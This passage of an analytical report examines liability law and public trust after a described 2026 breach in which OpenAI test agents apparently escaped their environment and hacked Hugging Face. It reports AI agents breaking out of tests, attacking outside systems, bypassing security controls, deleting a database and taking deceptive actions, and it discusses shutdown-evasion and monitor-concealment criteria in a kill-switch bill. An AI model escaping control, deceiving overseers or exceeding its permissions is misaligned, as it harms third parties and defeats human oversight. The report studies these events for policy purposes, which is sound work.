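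Under the directive, courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its release. According to an explanatory passage, manufacturers that design a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult for the victim, and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

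Hugging Face could not have used these rules against OpenAI, even if the breach had happened in Europe after the starting date. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and OpenAI had not put the main model in the breach on the market. Jer Crane would have had trouble too, because the directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, such as car rental firms' bookings.

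In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would class AI systems as products under federal law. Victims could sue a developer for designing a system carelessly, giving inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. A company that deployed someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed or intentionally misused the system.

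American judges can also apply existing product law to AI. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about design defects, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations.

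That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, which mostly produces words. It would probably be easier to apply to an agent that deletes a database, because a delete command does more than express an idea.

Judge Conway allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether the app was defective. In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google told the court they had agreed to settle. As a result, no jury heard the case and no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

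A lawsuit can blame both a product and the company that made it. When Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of ignoring safety warnings and letting "a dangerous product" reach millions of people (Fortune, 2026).

### A defence that California has banned

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger named Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to give him the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

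The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the case in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of a bill to prevent companies from making this kind of argument. AB 316 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law was a precaution, since the committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence.

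Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the bill's aim but feared that judges would exclude any evidence about what an AI system had done. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it still allowed, as the California Legislature recorded. The Assembly then approved it 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

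The final version lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, which limits how much the law helps victims. A company can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and it may use much of the same evidence to do so. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill did not make a victim's case easier to prove.

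### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to the suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs a whole community.

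California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is a very clear example of the maker explanation. Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

Yet Bonta relies on part of the agent explanation. He argues that OpenAI should have expected trouble because its models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". Nguyen and colleagues worried that describing a model's aims would make a breach look unforeseeable, but Bonta does so to argue the opposite.

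His most striking figure is the more than 80 times OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents during testing. The opening of the complaint doesn't show how many of these incidents happened before July, and only the earlier ones could have warned the company about the breach. The claim that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the breach is stronger evidence that it had warning, and OpenAI's own chronology partly supports that claim.

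OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

Other states have also focused on the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers about inadequate safeguards and oversight. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena over what he called a "complete lack of oversight".

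### Proposals that name the developer

Several proposals in Congress would also hold developers responsible for harm, but not all depend on carelessness. In September 2026, senators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This duty fits the maker explanation well because it concerns what the company does.

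The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. It was still a discussion draft in early December, with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On that description, Hugging Face would have to show what OpenAI's agents did to it, but not that anyone at OpenAI had made a bad decision. The draft puts the cost on the maker, but it does so when a model has done something its developer didn't want, which is close to the agent explanation.

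Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a separate proposal called the CLAIM Act in October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described it as draft legislation to help people harmed by AI obtain damages.

Colorado has already passed a law that divides fault between companies, though only for discrimination. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a provision in the 2026 law that replaced the state's AI Act. It applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision about someone and that person sues under the state's antidiscrimination law. The developer and the deployer bear fault in proportion to what each did wrong. If an employer rejects an applicant because of a biased ranking tool, the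 developer might bear most of the fault for training the tool on biased records, and the employer the rest for ignoring complaints. The law assigns no share of fault to the tool, so neither party can shift blame to it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make a company's fault easier to prove. The directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did, unless the defendant showed otherwise. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

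Recent incidents have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the case for a new attempt. The debate includes harm during testing, before a company has released anything, which is also a gap in the Product Liability Directive.

### Standards that don't depend on intent

Under some laws, liability depends on what a person knew or meant. An American politician who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot has no such state of mind, a company might avoid liability for false statements by having a chatbot make them.

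In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that today's AI programs don't have intentions as human beings do, but point out that the law can often assign liability without finding actual intent. It can presume that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. It can also judge conduct only by an objective standard, such as reasonable care. A driver who runs over a pedestrian while daydreaming is liable, whatever he intended.

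Ayres and Balkin want to judge AI programs by objective standards like these and make the people and companies behind the programs responsible for meeting them. They call the programs "agents" because the programs act for people, not because they have aims. They argue that a company should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a person with a program. In defamation, a company would have to take reasonable precautions against its chatbot making false statements about people, and the plaintiff would not have to prove that the chatbot was lying.

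Under this approach, someone who gives the agent explanation and someone who gives the defect explanation could agree on who should pay. The approach works less well for punishment, because the law usually treats deliberate harm as worse than careless harm. A court could still punish a company whose staff meant to do harm, but it could not treat an attack as worse because the machine had planned it.

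Porcaro would also drop the question of care. He thinks that if courts treated advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting, they might hold the provider that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, made a similar proposal in 2024. One advantage is that jurors would not have to study cutting-edge research to decide what a careful AI company would have done. Porcaro admits that courts might not accept the idea, because judges have traditionally used the category for physical injury and property damage, not for stolen data or financial loss. State legislatures could make the change themselves.

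### An act nobody foresaw

Suppose a family asks its household AI agent to reduce the electricity bill. The agent notices that the family has been paying for part of a neighbour's supply by mistake, so it writes to the power company in the neighbour's name and closes the neighbour's account. The heating goes off while the neighbour is away, and the pipes freeze, burst and flood the house. None of the developer's engineers had imagined anything like this.

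Under ordinary negligence law, the developer has a good defence if nobody could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm. AB 316 would not remove that defence.

Ayres and Balkin's approach leads to two results, depending on whose conduct the court examines. If the court compares the agent with a human assistant, the neighbour should win. A reasonable assistant doesn't impersonate people, and anyone who cuts off a house's heating in winter can foresee frozen pipes. The developer need not have foreseen this, just as an employer need not have predicted an employee's particular mistake. But if the court asks whether the developer took reasonable steps to reduce risk, the developer's foresight matters. Ayres and Balkin's argument supports asking either question. The comparison with a human assistant suits unforeseen acts better, and it is consistent with their principle that replacing a person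 with a program should not reduce a company's duty.

Treating AI as ultrahazardous seems simpler because the developer would be strictly liable, meaning it would pay however careful it was. But strict liability usually covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity so dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting in Washington State frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The state's supreme court refused to apply strict liability because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for frightening mink.

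A court would have to define the danger of AI in the same way. A definition limited to agents breaking into computer systems might not cover the flooded house, while one that included any harmful act nobody asked for would cover the house and almost everything else an agent might do wrong. The category also traditionally excludes common activities such as driving, so it would be a poor fit for a household assistant that millions of people had installed. It suits a company's tests of a powerful hacking model much better, because few people run such tests and the danger is well known.

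If the flood had happened in Europe, the neighbour would have a strong claim under the EU directive. Homeowners can reasonably expect that the software next door will not cut off their heating, and the directive's explanatory passage on unexpected behaviour describes this kind of product. The developer's best defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence. This defence would be hard to establish if experts already knew that such agents sometimes take unauthorised shortcuts, even if nobody had thought of this one.

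### Did public beliefs shape the rules?

Politicians who support these rules often mention public worry, but there is little sign that they were following a public view about why AI does harm. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says Americans are "rightly concerned" about AI and complains that companies' models break out of tests and hack other firms. Her colleague Don Beyer points instead to recent incidents and warnings from experts. Hashim and colleagues also mention opinion articles from both parties. Trahan writes about the safeguards voters are asking for, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran urges his party to answer voters' worries. These worries may have made the bills more likely, but people can fear AI whichever of the three explanations they hold, so the worry does not explain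 the choice of who should pay.

AB 316 seems to have been a response to lawyers rather than to public opinion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the Air Canada decision, a law journal article and letters from interest groups in support of the bill. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, warned that companies would argue in court that an autonomous AI should be held responsible instead of them. The bill also became law nine months before the breach.

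People who had suffered harm may have had more influence on the AI LEAD Act. Durbin and Hawley introduced it about two weeks after a Senate hearing at which Garcia and other parents described what chatbots had done to their children. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the testimony determined the bill's contents.

The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons has the most visible link to popular ideas about machines. The 2017 resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. These stories may have been only decoration, but the experts who wrote the open letter evidently thought such ideas had influenced the proposal.

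News coverage can also reach officials directly. State attorneys general cited reports from Reuters and Tom's Hardware in an August 4, 2026 letter to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI's agent had "escaped", a word that also appears in many news stories. Although this describes the AI as an actor, the attorneys general still held OpenAI to account by directing their demands at the company.

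Some rules resemble the answers people give in polls. About half of YouGov's respondents wanted both the company and the user to be legally responsible for harmful content. Colorado's law also divides fault between two parties, but they are the developer and the deployer, and the law concerns discrimination. Nothing shows that Colorado's legislators were following polls.

The law and the polls may disagree, however, on whether AI itself should be held responsible. In the Wisconsin survey, 65% of respondents agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for its decisions, yet Idaho, North Dakota and Utah don't let anyone sue it. Some respondents may have meant only that its developer should pay, which would not conflict with those laws. Bonta seems to expect some people to mean it literally. When he announced his suit, he rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines"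 (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

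## How explanations of failure affect trust in AI

After an AI system fails, its users have to decide whether to rely on it again. How they explain the failure should affect that decision, because the explanation suggests what else might go wrong. Experiments show that people carry distrust from one AI system to another, at least partly because they think AI systems are all alike. Researchers have barely tested whether trust depends on whether people attribute the failure to the system's aims, a defect or a company.

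### Trust that is right only on average

Trust calibration is the match between how much someone relies on a system and how reliable it is at a given task. For example, an assistant might get 95% of questions about spreadsheet formulas right but only 60% of questions about tax. A user who has noticed only that it is usually right might believe it is 78% accurate at both. She would look well calibrated in a survey about her overall trust in the assistant, because 78% is almost exactly its average accuracy across the two subjects, but she trusts it 17 points too little on formulas and 18 points too much on tax.

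Suppose she would get 75% of either kind right on her own. Given what she believes, she should hand every question to the assistant, and out of 100 of each kind she would get 155 right answers. If she did the tax questions herself and handed over the rest, she would get 170. Simply trusting the assistant less wouldn't fix this, because if she stopped using it she would get only 150.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how well people learn that an AI's accuracy varies by task. They gave 240 Americans a simulated AI that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants did ten of each, with the order of the tasks varied, and saw the correct answer every time. Those who rated the AI 10 points higher than others at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points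 higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues say a rational user would have judged the AI afresh on each task. That seems too strict, since a system's performance on one task is usually some evidence of how it will perform on another.

Participants also changed their minds slowly, about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. In the version that Biswas and colleagues used, the first answer should change a belief by:

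*(outcome − belief) ÷ (n + 1)*

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n* measures how firmly the person holds the belief, as an equivalent number of past answers. Someone who thinks the AI is 70% accurate, as firmly as if she had seen nine answers, should lower her estimate by 7 percentage points after one mistake. At the rate Biswas and colleagues found, she would lower it by 3 or 4.

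Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes experiments in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They therefore read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans, though an AI can fail at these and still perform well overall.

### What a failure should teach a user

Imagine a small firm that has read how a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database and now has to decide which tools to keep.

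If the firm thinks the cause was a defect, it should distrust the part that failed until someone fixes it. It could go back to Railway now that deletions have a longer delay, and it would have no new reason to doubt the agent's ability to design a web page. This response is right when the fault is in one part only and the repair covers it. It is riskier when the fault is in the model, because all of a model's abilities depend on the same learned numbers.

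If the firm thinks the agent was pursuing its task regardless of the consequences, it should worry about every job in which the agent might meet an obstacle. Good behaviour should also reassure the firm less, because the agent may not have met an obstacle yet, or someone may have been watching. This response is correct if the agent keeps the same aim across settings. The aim may not carry over fully, since OpenAI's tests after the July breach suggested that such behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

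A firm that blames an AI failure on the company that made the system should distrust all of that company's products, including ones that have never failed. That distrust would be justified if the same managers and incentives shaped all the products, but not if the failure happened because one team broke rules that the others followed.

None of these explanations by itself justifies distrusting a different company's AI. People would also have to believe that AI systems share their faults or aims, or that AI companies all behave alike. They will sometimes be right, because products from different companies can run on the same model, and developers may train their models in similar ways.

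### When one algorithm's failure counts against others

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies of government services with 3,724 people. In one, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had cut her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm or another person was to make mistakes in the same job in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

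Longoni and colleagues found the same pattern in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. The gap ranged from about 0.34 to 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary), a small to medium effect. Distrust of a careless employer can't explain the gap, because the employer was the same in both versions. The stories also didn't suggest that the algorithm had an aim, so people can distrust AI systems in general without adopting the agent explanation.

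Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so participants might have expected less of algorithms from the start. Another of the studies makes this less likely. Its 403 participants read about wrong benefit calculations in Michigan and were asked about mistakes in Arkansas. As in the other comparisons, they expected mistakes more from an algorithm (5.28) than from a person (4.39). But the ratings were almost equal (4.64 and 4.45) among those who had also read that the systems or people doing this work in different states had little in common. People who merely disliked algorithms would presumably have kept expecting mistakes from them.

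Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference to the gap, but human oversight did. After an algorithm failed in Michigan, people rated the chance of mistakes by a new algorithm in Ohio at 5.39. The rating was 4.30 if a person would make the final decision. But that person may approve whatever the algorithm suggests, in which case the reassurance is misplaced.

The study's title says that people "overgeneralize", which assumes that the systems really are different. This is only partly true of the July breach. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, so people had good reason to become warier of powerful agents from every developer, though not to stop asking an unrelated chatbot for recipes.

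### When an AI does harm on purpose

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one AI's deliberate misconduct damages the reputation of other AIs. Participants read about an office assistant, either human or AI. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant's group was to act immorally. The first experiment, with 720 people, asked about chatbot assistants or human assistants. The second, with 684, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general.

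| Group | Rating after ordinary download | Rating after deliberate sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Reading about one AI's sabotage raised people's suspicion of AIs in general by 1.1 points (roughly 0.8 standard deviations), while reading about one human's sabotage had no detectable effect on how they saw humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally. They had also met far more humans than AI systems, so a single case could reasonably change their view of AIs more. When people judged narrower groups, they also held one human assistant's misconduct against other human assistants, and this effect was not significantly different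 from the one for chatbots.

We would expect these results if people who accept the agent explanation distrust AI widely. But they don't show that the AI's intent caused the distrust, because the comparison assistant did no harm. A version in which Ezal installed the malicious software by mistake would have helped separate the effect of intent from the effect of harm. The ratings are also about morality, and someone who thinks a machine is unscrupulous can still trust its arithmetic.

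### Blaming one party and distrusting another

People don't necessarily distrust whomever they blame. A driver whose brakes fail, for example, may blame the manufacturer entirely but refuse to get back into the car. In two experiments, Schoenherr and Thomson asked university students to judge both responsibility and trustworthiness after failures of automation, and found that the two judgments differed. Students seemed to use different cues for each, and their answers were affected by the kind of technology and how autonomous it seemed.

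We therefore can't infer from experiments on blame whether people will keep using a system. Someone can hold OpenAI fully responsible for the breach and still distrust its agents. Schoenherr and Thomson also suggest that trust in an AI may partly reflect trust in the people who developed it. If so, a survey that finds low trust in AI may be measuring low trust in companies.

### What users of agents notice

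*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students' trust in a general-purpose agent, which can carry out actions as well as give answers, depended on the task. They seemed to withdraw trust for actions that were irreversible and visible to other people. Students could also regret delegating a task that the agent had done correctly, because it had gone further than they meant to allow. This looks like the narrow distrust that would be appropriate under the defect explanation, but people may simply be more careful when a mistake would have worse consequences for them.

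*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 23 types of failure from Reddit posts and asked 73 experienced users to judge five types each. Their willingness to delegate again depended on the type of failure, and they thought the types they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. Five of the 17 people asked about agents that bypass security controls said they had experienced this, compared with 15 of the 17 asked about agents that agree with users too readily. Some of the other 12 asked about security controls may have had an agent bypass one without knowing it. Users can adjust their trust only after failures they notice, so their own experience may leave them too confident that agents will avoid the most serious ones.

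Trust also depends on what a machine does after a failure. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that people's trust in a robot depended on the type of failure and on whether the robot showed awareness of it. Where the failure came in the sequence made no detectable difference. When a language model shows awareness of a failure, that is poor evidence that anything has changed. For example, the confession Crane got from his agent did nothing to prevent another deletion.

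### Over-reliance or blanket distrust

Critics of human-like language often worry that people who see a mind in an AI will rely on it too much. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined this with 410 American adults. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time. When it contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

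People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent, in abilities such as memory and reasoning, took its advice more often. For every extra 10 points on a 100-point scale, they took its advice about 3 percentage points more often. People who thought it more able to experience feelings such as happiness or fear took its advice slightly less often. Belief that ChatGPT was conscious had a correlation of −0.10 with taking its advice, and a Bayes factor of about 50 favoured no correlation over a positive one.

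The more conscious people thought ChatGPT was, the more they said they trusted it in general (a correlation of 0.25). Asking only about trust might have suggested that belief in AI consciousness leads to over-reliance, but people's choices showed no sign of this. The study didn't try to change anyone's beliefs, so it can't show what caused what. Colombatto and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people trusted self-driving vehicles more if the vehicles had human features such as a name or a voice.

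In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's beliefs with short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, based on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. Among 470 participants, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more of a mind than everyone else did (2.76 compared with 2.40 on a seven-point scale). But they reported less trust in the models' output than those who saw the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77).

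In a second study, 604 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 74–77% of the time, with no significant difference between groups that had seen different videos. Theta was wrong half the time, so every group relied on it too much, but describing AI as a companion did not measurably increase this over-reliance. Inie and colleagues' experiment on product descriptions also found little overall effect of wording on trust. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) found that human-like wording in a news story made no difference to how much of a mind 529 people thought these systems had.

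The evidence for blanket distrust is stronger, because Longoni and colleagues found it repeatedly and Manoli and colleagues found something similar for moral judgments. But this evidence doesn't show that describing AI in human terms causes the distrust. Longoni and colleagues' participants read about algorithms that calculated benefits, and distrust spread from one algorithm to others because they seemed alike. Explaining how AI systems differ might therefore prevent more unwarranted distrust than avoiding words like "wanted".

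The evidence for blanket distrust also consists mostly of what people say. Longoni and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour when they asked people whether they would apply for benefits. In one study, 201 people who were pregnant or had children under 18 said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits after an algorithm's failure than after a person's, by about one point out of seven, but none of them had to give up any money. People who say the July breach destroyed their trust in AI may still use it as before.

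Chen and colleagues did find one change in behaviour that would improve calibration. When Theta's answer contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. They were no less willing to accept its consistent answers. Thinking of AI as a machine seems to have made them more alert to contradictions, but it could not help them spot wrong answers that were consistent.

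## Whether talk of AI intent helps or hinders action on misalignment

Campaigners, researchers and politicians disagree about whether it helps to tell the public that an AI system had an aim of its own. Supporters think stories like that of the July 2026 breach make an abstract danger vivid enough to produce new rules. Opponents think such stories invite ridicule as science fiction, distract people from the harm AI already does, or give companies an excuse. Some AI safety researchers fear that officials who look only at the company will impose fines and demand better security, while nobody finds out why the models behaved as they did.

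The evidence is best on whether talk of AI intent is a distraction, and it mostly contradicts the critics who say it is. The other claims depend largely on what officials did after the breach. Several officials called the agents "rogue" and still investigated OpenAI, but the bill that relies most on the agent explanation might not have covered the breach.

### Fear of extinction and concern about present harm

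A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such talk distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harm or as a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job loss, than about extinction.

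The researchers had no obvious wish to defend talk of extinction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes called such talk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. She also stated her conclusion cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Freire and colleagues accept that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but say it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That caution is right, because a survey participant can worry about two things at once, whereas a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Another limitation is that the experiments concerned extinction, which people can fear without thinking that AI has aims.

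*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics' claims about institutions require evidence that each supposed effect happened, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it drew effort away from present harms. For example, critics who say that such talk increased investment in AI have to rule out the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more afraid. This shows that the critics' case is incomplete, but they could still be right.

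Legislators can also put both concerns in one bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill whose list of dangers includes loss of control and "scheming behavior" alongside serious erosions of civil liberties and competition.

### What persuades people to support rules

Some campaigners who want stronger rules also worry that frightening stories may not work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

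This advice helps a campaigner choose which harms to mention, but not how to explain them. When a chatbot worsens a teenager's depression, the harm is close and familiar, but a campaigner could still blame it on a manipulative machine, a faulty product or a company that ignored warnings.

In Engagious's focus groups, by contrast, the vivid story of the breach alarmed people more than executives' warnings had. But unlike the warnings, the story both featured a machine with an aim and described something that had really happened. Real events may persuade people regardless of how they are explained.

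A cleaner experiment would give each participant one of four accounts of the same harm: the AI pursued its own aim, the AI followed a criminal's orders, the AI malfunctioned, or the company ignored warnings. Participants would then say whether they supported particular rules, such as emergency shutdown powers, compulsory incident reports and larger fines. They would judge each rule separately, because a story about a rogue machine might increase support for shutdown powers but not for fines.

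SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a 'kill switch' after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) said that the plan might sound too close to Hollywood science fiction. A Democrat and a Republican still sponsored it together, though fear of ridicule may have put off other politicians who said nothing.

### A kill switch for unintended goals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large AI companies keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or stop a system after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

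- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator".

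The bill's examples of the last kind include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without permission.

The government can therefore act on an ordinary malfunction only after it does enormous damage, but it can act on an unintended goal even if nobody gets hurt. This difference reflects the agent explanation. It makes sense if a system that pursues the wrong goal is likely to do something worse later. It also makes the government's power to act depend heavily on whether the system had a goal, which is hard to establish. The state laws on reporting deceptive models have the same problem.

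The sponsors had this definition before the breach became public. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach, and the 2025 Senate bill had used similar ideas even earlier. The breach probably gave the sponsors a larger audience.

That may be why the bill fits the breach so badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that companies offer to others. The breach began during a test, and OpenAI had not released the main model. A government lawyer could reply that nobody was testing Hugging Face's servers, and that OpenAI did sell access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered a few of the agents. The bill also defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents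 had left. But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the law did not apply.

OpenAI's main failure was taking weeks to recognise how serious the agents' behaviour was, and a shutdown power would not have addressed that either. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, starting only when they become aware of it. The shutdown power would have been more useful at the end of July, when OpenAI was still finding copies of related models to switch off.

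The bill would help investigators study a model's motives by requiring a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and records of what the model did. Experts could then run the model and test how it behaves, which METR could not do with the main model in the breach. But the bill does not specify what an incident report must contain, and it exempts non-public information in these reports from freedom of information laws. Officials might therefore learn why a model acted as it did without the public finding out.

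At the end of November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the new session in January.

### Politicians who say "rogue" and ask about managers

Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI suggests that someone can talk of rogue AI and still hold the company responsible. Hawley, a Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. He wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9 about "AI models going rogue" and cited researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that he also called the company's conduct "reckless" and demanded internal communications and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he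 particularly criticized OpenAI for not taking more drastic action once researchers knew what the agents were doing. He gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions.

Hawley therefore uses the agent explanation to argue that the matter is urgent and the maker explanation to decide what to ask for. The documents he wants suit an inquiry into recklessness. They could also provide evidence about the danger he fears most, but only if the technical records show what the models were trying to do as well as what managers knew.

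Nguyen and colleagues could answer that the excuse comes later, once the company's experts get involved. An opening letter can't show whether that happens, but it does show that an official can use the word "rogue" and still start with management.

We also can't attribute the inquiry to the breach alone. Axios links the growing alarm in Congress to public warnings from several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hawley quoted some of them. A week later, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

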